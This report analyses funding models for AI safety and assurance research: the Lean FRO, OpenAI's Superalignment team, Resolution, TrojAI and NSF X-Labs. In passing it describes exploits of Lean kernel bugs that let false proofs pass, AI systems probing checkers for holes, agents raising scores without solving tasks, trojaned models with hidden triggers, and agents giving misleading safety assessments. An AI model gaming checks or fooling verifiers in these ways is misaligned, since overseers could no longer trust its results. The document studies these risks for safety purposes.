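| Forest Neurotech | Brain imaging by ultrasound | The first human brain-activity images made with an ultrasound chip |
| Dragonfly | A telescope for very faint matter | First images from a prototype |
| IMPRINT | Tracing past disease through immune cells | A statistical model of how some immune cells develop |
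| Lean FRO (launched 2023) | Software for checking proofs | A tool that leading mathematicians and AI companies use |

These are Convergent's own accounts. Other scientists can check them by downloading the datasets and software, but they can't work out how often FROs succeed, because the list leaves out what each organisation had promised by that date. It also names no FRO that closed or missed a milestone. Marblestone told FAS that a small number had turned into new non-profits, but did not say which.

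The record is also short. Marblestone told MIT that people should judge FROs over about ten years, which would be 2031 for the first two. Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment". Marblestone was less cautious in saying that "no other entity could have released these tools". Lean, the FRO product closest to assurance research, already existed when its FRO began.

### What Lean does

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs. A user states a theorem, then gives commands, called tactics, that fill in the steps. Lean expands these into a complete proof, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

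The Lean FRO (2026) gives the example of a general-purpose AI system that translated zlib, a program for compressing files, from C into Lean and proved an important property of it. For any data *d* up to a chosen size, and at any compression level, the theorem is:

decompress(compress(*d*, level)) = *d*

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since a pair of programs that just copied their input would satisfy it too. The Lean version also passed a conventional test suite, which should help to catch programs like that. As in Safeguarded AI, people still have to decide whether the theorem guarantees what they need.

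### Ten years of work before the FRO

Leonardo de Moura started Lean in 2013 at Microsoft Research. He had already created Z3, an automatic reasoning program that helped Microsoft catch thousands of software defects. Z3 worked less well for proving whole programs correct because a small edit to the code could break the proof. De Moura wanted Lean to combine automatic reasoning with proofs that a person could guide.

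Many others contributed over the next decade. Lean FRO's *People* lists past developers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Bonn, among other places. The current version, Lean 4, was officially released in 2023 after years of development. Mathematicians, many of them volunteers, built a shared library called Mathlib, which by June 2026 had more than 270,000 theorems from over 750 contributors.

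Lean had also proved useful to mathematicians by then. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for help checking one of his proofs, which he still slightly doubted. A team led by Johan Commelin finished checking it in Lean in 2022, with only minor corrections. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich set up the FRO in August 2023 to improve and maintain a tool that already had devoted users, so MIT gives the FRO too much credit when it says the organisation released the language in 2024.

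Lean was already an established tool when its focused research organisation (FRO) began, which saved the FRO much of the adoption stage. Google DeepMind used Lean in the AI system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, less than a year after the FRO began. A new organisation with an unfamiliar tool could hardly expect such early use.

### Promises and progress

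In its first roadmap, the FRO promised that over five years it would make Lean faster and easier to use, automate more of the proving and write better documentation. It also promised to make Lean self-sustaining. One measure of progress was the "overhead factor", the length of a proof in Lean divided by its length in ordinary prose, which was often above 20 in 2023.

Twenty engineers now work on these problems. One of their main products is grind, a tactic that keeps a shared record of known facts, merges expressions that must be equal, and lets several specialised solvers add their conclusions. The roadmaps for the third and fourth years don't give a new overhead factor, so it is hard to say how much shorter proofs have become.

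Another product, SymM, is more important for assurance. Proving a property of a large program produces thousands of small conditions to check. With Lean's older framework, the time this took grew faster than the program. In a test that a Google engineer designed, SymM's time grew in proportion to the program's length. An experimental verification tool built in Lean was about three times slower than Dafny, an established rival. After its developer moved it to SymM, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks. These preliminary results come from the FRO, whose intern did the work.

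Other work has been late. Several items promised in the third-year roadmap, which ran to July 2026, reappear in the plan for September 2026 to February 2027.

| Promised by July 2026 | Status in the next plan |
|---|---|
| A near-final version 1.0 of the standard library | Basic modules should move "close to stabilization" |
| An automatic code formatter | Still to ship |
| New notation that makes programs easier to verify | Still to finish |
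| A compiler that uses memory more efficiently | Design first, with building to start in early 2027 |
| Web pages and PDFs from one Lean document | Working, but not yet reliable enough |

These delays are ordinary for a software project, and a funder can see them because the FRO publishes its plans. The team has also changed direction on purpose. It now plans six months ahead instead of a year because its field is changing quickly. It decided against building a debugger, which users often request, because AI agents are getting good at finding bugs without one. Three of its projects now rely on AI agents to write mathematics or verified software, or keep a public record of proofs that Lean has checked.

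However, an FRO has limited freedom to change course. The Lean FRO can drop a feature, but it can't move its money to a rival proof assistant the way an ARPA-style manager could.

### Who uses Lean

The Lean FRO reports that Lean has more than 250,000 installations through two online stores for code editors, and that over 9,000 projects on GitHub depend on it. Installations overstate use because some people never open the software again. The FRO had promised to track monthly active users, which would be more informative.

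The industrial examples are better evidence. Amazon's cloud division has put a program that has been proved correct into a service that lets companies analyse shared data. The program adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out one person's details. The proof is more than 12,000 lines long. Microsoft is using Lean to verify parts of its main cryptographic library as engineers rewrite it in the programming language Rust. The proofs apply directly to the Rust code, so the engineers don't need to keep a simplified copy for verification.

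AI has made this work much faster. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Anthropic's Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for financial contracts. The project produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey had to supply the new proof strategies. With HACMS's tools, people with doctorates had to do most of this work.

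The most ambitious project is Signal Shot, an attempt to verify Signal's messaging protocol and Rust code. Signal is working on it with the Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation, represented by the physicist Max Tegmark. If it succeeds, it will show that Lean can handle a large product that people already depend on. An AI auditor could use similar methods on the software around a model, for example to prove that the model can't send a command without permission. The auditor can't yet use Lean to check whether the model itself is honest, because nobody has defined honesty precisely enough to state it in a theorem.

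### Checking a proof the day after its discovery

On 18 October 2026 OpenAI's models found a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI had a Lean version the next day and published both on 26 October, as it explained in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

Scholze's proof had taken people well over a year to check. AI probably explains most of the difference, but it needed a large library to build on and a language that could handle a long proof. It also helped that Lean was public, because other mathematicians would have had little reason to trust a private checker written by OpenAI. With Lean, they can run the check themselves and concentrate on whether OpenAI stated the conjecture correctly.

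Nobody has measured how much the FRO contributed to this. De Moura's earlier work and the volunteers' library were essential, and OpenAI might have managed with an older version of Lean. The case for the FRO is that somebody has to keep the language fast, repair it and keep new releases working with the library. University researchers get little credit for this work, and a company would be tempted to build what its own customers wanted.

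### Two bugs in a week

Lean's reliability depends on its kernel, and in July 2026 researchers found two serious bugs in it. Either could make Lean accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the FRO released a fix on 22 July. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that this bug didn't affect comparator, the tool it recommends for checking proofs that might be dishonest.

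The second bug came to light through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of numbers. Ramana Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance and published it on 25 July. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The FRO had a fix an hour later, according to the developers' account that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

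A different checker, nanoda, rejected the trick. But Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that an attacker could write a single proof that exploits both this bug and a different one in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated. If an attacker can study both checkers, using two therefore helps less than it might seem to.

According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported a bug of this kind in the kernel of the previous version, Lean 3, during its lifetime. But that kernel had fewer features and never faced attackers with powerful AI models. Any scheme that trusts AI-written proofs because a checker has approved them, as Safeguarded AI does, has to assume that some AI systems will look for holes in the checker.

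Kumar's proof was fairly easy to catch. Both human reviewers and Claude could see that it cheated, according to a comment in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*. The commenter bets that within a year a false proof will get past both human and AI reviewers. Kumar also had a commercial reason for the demonstration, since he was launching a company that uses Candle, a rival checker whose own code has been formally verified.

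The FRO's response is a good argument for paying people to maintain such tools. Volunteers might also have fixed the bug within an hour, but a funder couldn't have counted on that. The next release plan includes a single command that rechecks a proof with every kernel supplied with Lean. The FRO wants ordinary users to make a habit of running it, and has promised to support more independent checkers.

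### Paying for Lean after 2028

The Lean FRO's five-year mission ends in the summer of 2028, a few months after the Illinois audit duty begins. Its first funders were Simons Foundation International, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin, according to its launch notice (2023). Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, added money in July 2025, according to a Lean FRO presentation.

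The Lean FRO planned to become a permanent foundation like those that support Linux and the programming language Rust, but its roadmap to February 2027 doesn't mention the plan. The FRO may be negotiating in private, but an auditor deciding whether to build a procedure around Lean would want to know who will fix bugs in its kernel in 2029.

If each of the 20 engineers cost $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the total would be $5 million a year. That is small for the companies that use Lean, but each would prefer the others to pay, since Lean is free for everyone. A foundation that relied on a few AI companies would also have to protect its independence if regulators used Lean to check those companies' products.

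### Governments adopt the model

The UK government has funded two focused research organisations through ARIA, both too new to judge. According to Convergent Research (2026), ARIA gave an initial £14 million to Meridial, which is building a microscope to track brain connections in living animals, and £7 million to Echo Labs, which is developing ways to measure and forecast the health of ecosystems.

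The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is attempting something much larger. In December 2025 it asked for comments on a programme called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion. In May 2026 it renamed the programme X-Labs and increased the budget to $1.5 billion over ten years, NSF announced. NSF's terms divide the funding into phases:

- **Phase 0:** up to $1.5 million over 9 to 12 months, to develop the plan and set up the organisation.
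- **Phase 1:** up to $50 million a year for about two to three years, for teams that pass a review.
- **Phase 2:** further support of no fixed length, after another review.

The full $1.5 billion would support ten labs for three years at the maximum rate. NSF requires each lab to control its own hiring, spending and inventions, and to make decisions in "days not weeks". Like AISI, NSF pays only after a team completes a milestone, which will be hard on a new organisation without savings.

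NSF had expected to choose teams in the first half of 2026, according to the American Institute of Physics. It was late, announcing on 7 December 2026 that it intended to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. One of them, Theia Labs, belongs to Convergent. Theia may have to become more independent, because the Phase 1 rules forbid a lab from sharing its board with a parent institution.

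Even if Phase 0 starts this month and takes only nine months, the first fully funded lab won't begin until September 2027, 21 months after NSF first asked for comments. A safety funder could move faster if it already had a team in mind. But an open search for founders, followed by a trial period, could easily use most of the time before a 2028 deadline.

### Why there is no clear AI safety example

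None of the nine FROs in Convergent's 2025 list began as an AI safety project, and neither did Meridial or Echo Labs. NSF's five X-Labs topics don't include safety either, although NSF asked for suggestions for more topics in September 2026. The closest attempt may have been in ARIA's residency, where one of the five teams worked on hardware for governing AI. Delaney would most like to offer a prize for a similar technology. ARIA also planned an £18 million non-profit, much like an FRO, to develop AI for Safeguarded AI, but it cancelled the award. Resolution, the non-profit that former AISI staff founded in 2026, also resembles an FRO.

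Marblestone and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Convergent was investigating FROs for controlling AI systems. Convergent might struggle to recruit for them. It has attracted good scientists without offering tenure or shares, but it admits that it is hard to compete with large technology companies when hiring for the best-paid jobs, and AI safety needs many of the same engineers.

It is also hard to say exactly what an alignment research organisation would build, as Marblestone requires, just as it is hard to write criteria for alignment prizes. Assurance has more concrete possible products, such as a permanent collection of models with hidden triggers, which a team could keep up to date now that TrojAI has ended. On the UK timetable, if the search for founders opened in January 2027, the organisation would launch in about January 2028 and then need years to build its product. A funder who wants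 a tool for the first Illinois audits would do better to look for a useful one that already exists and pay a team to maintain it, as Lean's funders did.

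## Superalignment and Resolution: dedicated alignment teams

Alignment research has no established FRO, but two dedicated teams have shared some of an FRO's features. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, gave it four years to solve alignment, and disbanded it after ten months. Resolution, a non-profit that former AISI staff helped to found in June 2026, has the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has made.

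### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI asked the Superalignment team to work out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, follow human intentions. AI companies mostly trained chatbots by having people rate the chatbots' answers. This method stops working when people can't judge the answers, for example when a model writes a million lines of complicated code and someone has to decide whether it is safe to run.

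Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wanted to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then use huge amounts of computing power to expand its work. They divided the job into three parts:

- **Training:** use AI to help people evaluate other AI systems, and learn how models apply human feedback to tasks that nobody can check.
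- **Validation:** search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in a model's internal workings.
- **Stress-testing:** train misaligned models on purpose and see whether the team's methods catch them.

OpenAI wanted to solve the core technical problems by July 2027 and produce evidence that would convince other researchers it had done so, though it admitted that it might fail. Success was much harder to judge than in HACMS, which was tested by having hackers try to take over the helicopter.

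### A weak teacher and a strong student

In the team's best-known experiment, published in December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues studied whether people could supervise a system smarter than themselves. No such system existed, so they used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, on the often mistaken answers of a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was four years older.

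GPT-4 usually did better than its teacher, though it could have learned to copy the teacher's mistakes. The researchers measured how much of the gap it closed between the teacher's score and the score it would get if trained on correct answers. Suppose the teacher scores 60% and GPT-4 would score 90% with correct answers. If GPT-4 scores 81% after learning from the teacher, it has closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. On language tasks, the researchers got GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 by encouraging it to trust its own confident answers when it disagreed with the teacher.

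The method worked much less well when GPT-4 predicted which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products. The experiment also didn't include a strong model that was trying to mislead its teacher. It gave other researchers an inexpensive way to study the problem but didn't come close to solving it.

OpenAI also funded outside research with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. They offered $10 million in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, plus $150,000 fellowships for graduate students. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, OpenAI promised decisions within four weeks of the closing date and welcomed people who had never worked on alignment. At least half the money came from Schmidt's philanthropy, according to a comment on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*.

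### The promised computing power

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 half a dozen people familiar with its Superalignment team told Fortune that the team had never received anything close to that. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets.

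The pledge was hard to enforce because OpenAI hadn't said how to calculate it. Suppose the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. Over four years, alignment researchers would get 80 units if the pledge meant 20% every year, but only 20 if it meant 5%. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI could have provided 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. The company could then have given the team almost nothing in its first ten months and still kept the pledge. OpenAI had also pledged the computing to the problem rather than to the team specifically, which it called its "chief basic research bet", so work by other teams might have counted.

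Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", so the shortage is well supported even if nobody outside OpenAI knows the exact share. Five sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

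Sutskever never came back to work after Altman's return and formally left in May 2024. According to the sources, nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Leike resigned two days after Sutskever left, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

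Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep improving with each model. They emphasised rigorous testing and a "very tight feedback loop". This approach can reasonably be defended, because researchers can learn a lot from the models a company is about to release. But OpenAI had given the team a different job, and the people who do this work have to meet product deadlines.

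### What survived the team

Some of the research continued. In June 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published a method that broke GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, some of which matched concepts that people could recognise. The following year Arb Research still listed teams at OpenAI working on alignment, interpretability and robustness. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

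Anthropic later took up two of the team's ideas. According to its paper *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, it had its Claude models look for ways to use weak AI models to train stronger ones, then asked them to reduce ten common alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. Anthropic reports that the Claude models' best method beat ideas from experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times as large. This is an early version of the automated researcher that OpenAI wanted, though it worked on problems that already had a score to improve.

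### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution also wants AI to do much of its research, but it doesn't plan to train a large model for that. It uses commercial coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, much as ARIA decided to rely on outside companies' models for Safeguarded AI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, leads Resolution. Its other founders include Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who was head of research at Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. The founders called it Sequent until they discovered a start-up with the same name, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

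Resolution's founders think AI companies mostly fix alignment problems after finding them, without knowing when the fixes will fail. A model might behave well in every test and then behave badly in a months-long project that nobody could test in advance. Resolution aims to find reasons to expect good behaviour before anyone builds such a system.

Theory is also supposed to help people check research done by AI agents. If agents produce a thousand results a week, people won't have time to check them all. Some experiments will look good by chance, or because an agent found a way to raise the score without solving the problem. A theory lets researchers predict what an experiment should show, so they can discard results that don't fit or find out where the theory is wrong. They can also check a proof step by step, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

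Debate, a method Irving helped to invent, shows how this might work. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person or a weaker AI judges them. A theorist might prove that, under certain assumptions, honest arguments win when both sides argue as well as possible. But the proof doesn't help if ordinary training never gets the systems to argue that well. Researchers who study how networks learn could work out which strategies training is likely to produce, then test their predictions on real models. Resolution wants both kinds of researcher in one organisation because ideas move slowly between separate ones. If separate teams compare notes every six months and superintelligence is three years away, they can do so only six times before it arrives.

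A proof about debate depends on simplified assumptions, and somebody still has to decide whether they resemble a real AI system. Resolution's founders acknowledge this difficulty. Two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, wrote a paper on automated research with Bowkis, Buhl and others. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that AI agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment without intending to deceive, because much of alignment research involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Anthropic's agents could use benchmarks to check whether they were improving. Resolution hopes theory can provide some of that feedback where there is no benchmark, but nobody has shown that it can on a large scale.

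### A $160 million grant in six weeks

Resolution originally hoped to raise $100–150 million. In July 2026 it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, Pirate Wires (2026) reports. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is the base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to other organisations.

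Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. AISI took 205 days to award less than a quarter as much through the Alignment Project. But Coefficient had only one applicant to assess, and Irving was already prominent in the field. Coefficient has also simplified its procedures, so a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It took 12 days to approve an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute that will encourage other top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

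Hiring will take much longer, as Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028, after the Illinois audit duty begins. The founders think superintelligence may arrive in the next few years, so the organisation might reach its full size with little time left. Coefficient answers this sort of worry by arguing that money is more useful now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan.

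The budget leaves plenty for computing. If Resolution averaged 50 staff and spent the whole grant over three years, it would have more than $1 million per person per year. Resolution promises to pay well above what non-profits and universities usually pay, though it can't match the shares that AI companies offer.

Unlike the reviews that FROs and NSF's X-Labs face, the conditions on the last $52 million concern staff and computing needs rather than findings, so Resolution could meet them without making much progress on alignment. Such conditions are probably sensible for theory, where a two-year milestone could push researchers towards easy theorems. But Coefficient will have to judge the research itself when deciding whether to renew the grant.

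### What Resolution had done by December 2026

Resolution opened its first hiring round soon after launch. It has since recruited a team for agent foundations, the theoretical study of how minds form goals, make decisions and reason about themselves. The five members are Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They are continuing a line of research from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in AI safety.

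Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that slowing the race to build it is generally a higher priority than technical safety research. He also worried that Resolution's work on automation might make AI more capable, though his best guess is that it will avoid this. A funder who believed only in short timelines would have little reason to pay for this team, but one who is unsure when superintelligence will arrive would have more.

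An early paper by Resolution's researchers, *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026), illustrates what they mean by combining theory and experiment. They studied simple machines that read a string of symbols and either accept or reject it, and collected 38,019 that gave the right answer on every test string but worked differently inside. Accepted and rejected strings passed through the same intermediate state in some machines but not in others, and nobody could tell the two kinds apart from their test answers.

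The researchers used a technique originally developed for neural networks. They calculated how strongly each part of a machine would respond if one input became slightly more common, and put the numbers in a grid with a row for each input and a column for each part. They proved that keeping the two kinds of string apart forces certain blocks of the grid to have a rank of at most two, so every row in such a block is a combination of the same two rows. Their measurements matched this result, and in this collection only machines that kept the strings apart showed the pattern.

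An auditor would like to do the same for a chatbot, because two models could pass the same tests for very different reasons. But these machines had only five states, whereas a language model has billions of weights. The paper also includes little about what Coefficient's money paid for. The researchers did most of the work while three of them were at Timaeus, and ARIA funded it.

### How closely the teams resemble an FRO

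| | Typical FRO | Superalignment | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Home** | Non-profit | Team inside a company | Non-profit |
| **Aim** | One tool, dataset or method | The core problems of aligning superintelligence | Many lines of theory and related experiments |
| **Length** | Three to seven years | Four years planned, ten months in practice | Plans to keep growing |
| **Staff** | 10 to 30 | About 25 when it closed | 40 to 80 planned by mid-2028 |
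| **Resources** | $20–50 million | A share of the company's computing, set every quarter | $108 million, with up to $52 million more |

Superalignment had the size and fixed term of an FRO, while Resolution has the legal form of one and plans to publish most of its work. Neither set out to build a single product, the feature that most helps funders monitor an FRO. The Lean FRO's funders can see that its code formatter is late, but Resolution's funder can't tell whether a theory of how networks learn is six months behind.

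### Control, access and independence

The most important difference between the two teams is who controls their resources. Superalignment had to ask OpenAI for computing power every quarter and compete for it with products that earned money. Resolution has its own budget and can buy what it needs. A company that wanted to repeat OpenAI's experiment could reduce the problem by publishing how much computing power the team will get each quarter and letting someone outside the product teams release it to them.

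Superalignment had better access to models than Resolution does. Its researchers could train GPT-4 and study its internal activity, which outsiders couldn't do. Resolution expects the most advanced models to stay private for long periods. It warns that companies may refuse to share them with an outside group that lacks strong security, or may need someone else's permission to share them. Resolution wants to be large partly to spread the cost of that security over many projects. For now, it depends on AI companies for its research tools and any special access, and a company could restrict either.

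Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company but decided against it, partly because they want to be free to say loudly that alignment is going badly if they find that it is. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, because urgent problems with the next model take priority over everything else. Superalignment's history supports both concerns. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares if they spoke openly, and Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by emphasising tests of models in development.

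Resolution depends on a sole funder instead of a host company. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, suggests testing whether a field relies too heavily on one funder by asking whether anyone else could take over if that funder left. In AI safety, he writes, Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other funder, and he has heard organisations ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan. Lewars advises donors and runs his own fund, so he has an interest in money being spread across more funders, as he admits. But his test is fair, and Resolution would struggle to replace its funder today.

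Resolution plans to seek more funders once it has shown that its approach works. Some of their money may come from the industry it studies. Coefficient's chief executive projects that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). A fall in the value of AI companies could therefore shrink the budgets of the groups that scrutinise them.

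### Does one large team narrow the field?

Coefficient promised Resolution almost as much as the $168 million it committed to all technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Critics of concentrated funding would worry that if Irving and his colleagues misjudge which ideas are promising, a large part of the field will make the same mistake.

Coefficient's other grants weaken this objection. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion to the same areas in 2026, so Resolution's share is less than a sixth of that. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Neither group relies on Resolution's theories. Resolution can also argue that it adds variety to the field, since AI companies already spend heavily on experiments and no other large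 organisation specialises in alignment theory.

Research directors at Resolution will choose their own projects and hire their own staff. Gillen's team openly disagrees with some of its colleagues, which is a good sign. But the directors all report to Irving, and Resolution can't give a rejected idea the second hearing it might get from an independent funder. Lewars acknowledges that having more funders brings a different risk, because a harmful project can go ahead if just one of them agrees to fund it. He thinks a handful of large funders who share information would be safer than one funder or a hundred.

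The concern is stronger when applied to people, because Coefficient can give more money to rival groups but can't quickly produce more experienced alignment researchers. Resolution drew its founders from two existing teams, and in the same year AISI dropped its plan for a second round of Alignment Project grants. Resolution admits that it may worsen the shortage of people who can lead new organisations. At launch it had no plans to train early-career researchers, although Gillen's team now intends to hire some later.

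Resolution says it may use its budget to make grants to smaller outside groups. That would spread the money, but Resolution would still choose which of its rivals to support. Coefficient could avoid this by asking someone outside Resolution to award the grants.

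## What the cases share and where they differ

Resolution secured its grant in six weeks but expects to spend about two years hiring. The other cases have similar gaps between the decision to fund research and its first use.

The eight cases include more than a dozen schemes, and the table covers twelve of them. The columns for first usable result and time to use start from the public launch, because funders rarely say when they decided to go ahead. These times therefore leave out most of the design stage.

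| Scheme | Structure | Money | Time to award | First usable result | Time to use | Goal met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants | Grants with quick review | Over $50m | Days | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for fast payment |
| RADx Tech | Staged funding, chosen by panels | Up to $500m in first call | Unknown (35 days to a decision) | About 5 months | About 5 months | Yes, by NIH's figures |
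| RECOVER | Large programme with no single leader | $1.15bn at first | Unknown | 68 months for a drug trial | Unknown | No treatment found |
| HACMS | ARPA-style | $50–80m | About 6 months | About 2 years | Unknown | Yes, technically |
| Safeguarded AI | ARPA-style | £59m | Unknown | None yet | None yet | Original goal dropped |
| TrojAI | ARPA-style, with a public leaderboard | Unknown | At least 8 months | 13 months, to the first test round | Unknown | Partly, for small models |
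| Alignment Project | Peer-reviewed grants | £27m | About 8 months (estimate) | About 14 months, for papers | Unknown | Too early |
| AI Cyber Challenge | Prize with seed money | $29.5m in prizes | Under 12 months | 2 years | Under 3 years | Mostly |
| ARC's latent-knowledge contest | Prize | $274,000 | Unknown | About 2 months, for proposals | Unknown | Partly |
| Lean FRO | FRO | Unknown | No open call | Existed at launch | In use at launch | Partly, with work due to 2028 |
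| Superalignment | Team inside a company | Unknown | No open call | 5 months, for a paper | Unknown | No |
| Resolution | One large grant | $160m | 6 weeks to confirmation | Too early | Too early | Too early |

The time to use is known for only three of the twelve cases, although a funder with a deadline needs that figure most. Funders know when they pay people, but usually nobody has the job of finding out when an outsider first relied on the work.

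### The longest stage

Selection was rarely the longest stage. The HACMS teams worked for under five years, and eight years after they finished, DARPA was still listing obstacles to wider use. RECOVER took 31 months to enrol its first patient in a drug trial and another 37 to get the result. TrojAI's test rounds lasted four and a half years. The exception is the Alignment Project, whose winners waited 205 days for an announcement, longer than the six months its shortest projects were expected to last.

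The pandemic schemes that chose quickly also got results quickly, but they mostly backed people who had already started, and patients and hospitals were waiting for the products. The AI and software cases don't show the same pattern. HACMS paid its teams sooner than TrojAI or the Alignment Project did, yet took the longest of the three to produce a first result. This is weak evidence about the effect of fast selection, since a hack-resistant quadcopter is much harder to produce than a set of test models or a paper. But it suggests that the difficulty of the task affects how soon results arrive more than a few extra months of selection do.

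A shorter application also leaves researchers more time for research, whether or not the award comes sooner. In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, more than 55% said they spent over a quarter of their working hours on grant applications, though people who chose a fast alternative may dislike paperwork more than most scientists do.

### How often adoption failed

Five of the schemes aimed to deliver working technology and did so at least in part. Adoption went well in RADx Tech and Lean, where users were already waiting or had already arrived, but it was the weakest step in the other three. HACMS lacked a buyer who insisted on proofs, and the AI Cyber Challenge's software depended on cloud computers that the organisers then shut down.

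TrojAI's detectors, by contrast, needed substantial new work for each type of model, whereas IARPA had wanted "easily integrable software" that could check an AI model before deployment. As a result, the test data proved more useful to outsiders than the detectors did. Peraton's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reports that the programme produced more than 150 academic publications and that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, used the data to develop firewall-like defences. Peraton led one of the teams and has an interest in the programme's reputation, but the Turing Institute example is plausible.

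Three out of five is a small sample, but it suggests that funders should name a first user early, because giving the task to specialist staff later may not be enough. ARPA-E has a "tech-to-market" team that helps researchers get technology out of the laboratory, but a National Academies committee concluded that the agency should rethink that effort, according to Azoulay and colleagues, who all worked on the review.

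### When AI progress changed the problem

| Scheme | What changed | Who could notice | Who could act | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Companies' models improved faster than planned | The programme director | The director, with the chief executive's approval | About a year of surprises, then perhaps days |
| TrojAI | Language models overtook small classifiers | The test team and the performers | The test team, by adding a round | 14 months from Llama's release |
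| AI Cyber Challenge | Much better language models came out between rounds | Every team | Teams for their own systems, DARPA for the rules | Under 12 months |
| Alignment Project | No known case yet | Each research team | Each team for its own project, AISI for any new round | Unknown |
| Lean FRO | AI agents became good at finding bugs | Staff and users | The FRO's leaders | Within a yearly plan |

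ARIA took far longer to notice the problem with its machine-learning award than to act on it. ARIA expects each programme to seek something that is "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If it had checked the award against that condition every few months, it might have stopped sooner.

The delay may also have hurt teams that ARIA had not paid to prepare. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) set a deadline of 1 October 2025 and let anyone apply, including teams preparing at their own expense. Ammann's current call for cybersecurity teams at least warns applicants that ARIA may pause it, close it early or make no awards in a given round.

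TrojAI's researchers anticipated language models but had to wait for Meta to release one they could test. The AI Cyber Challenge adapted faster because each team could switch to a new model without asking permission. Prizes have this advantage only while the goal stays worthwhile. If a company had begun selling an excellent bug-fixing system in 2024, the teams would still have had good reason to compete for DARPA's prize money, and DARPA could hardly have withdrawn the prize without damaging its reputation.

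A researcher with a grant can often adjust one project, but nobody can easily move money from a project that progress has made pointless to one that has become urgent. AISI could stop paying a team that missed its milestones, but a team could meet every milestone while working on a question that no longer mattered.

### Three causes of failure

Some failures result from the funding structure itself. Competitors for a prize have reasons to hide their methods, and they will meet the stated goal in whatever way is easiest, as ARC found when the leading entries relied on sampling. Peer reviewers can choose 60 good projects without anyone being given the job of combining them. An FRO is tied to its own product even if a rival's turns out better.

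ARPA-style programmes have a problem with accountability. Azoulay and colleagues point out that managers leave after a few years, so a programme's success or failure may not affect their next job. Their reputation among researchers provides some informal discipline. The model also relies on researchers telling managers about confidential work, and they would soon share less with an agency that mishandled their ideas.

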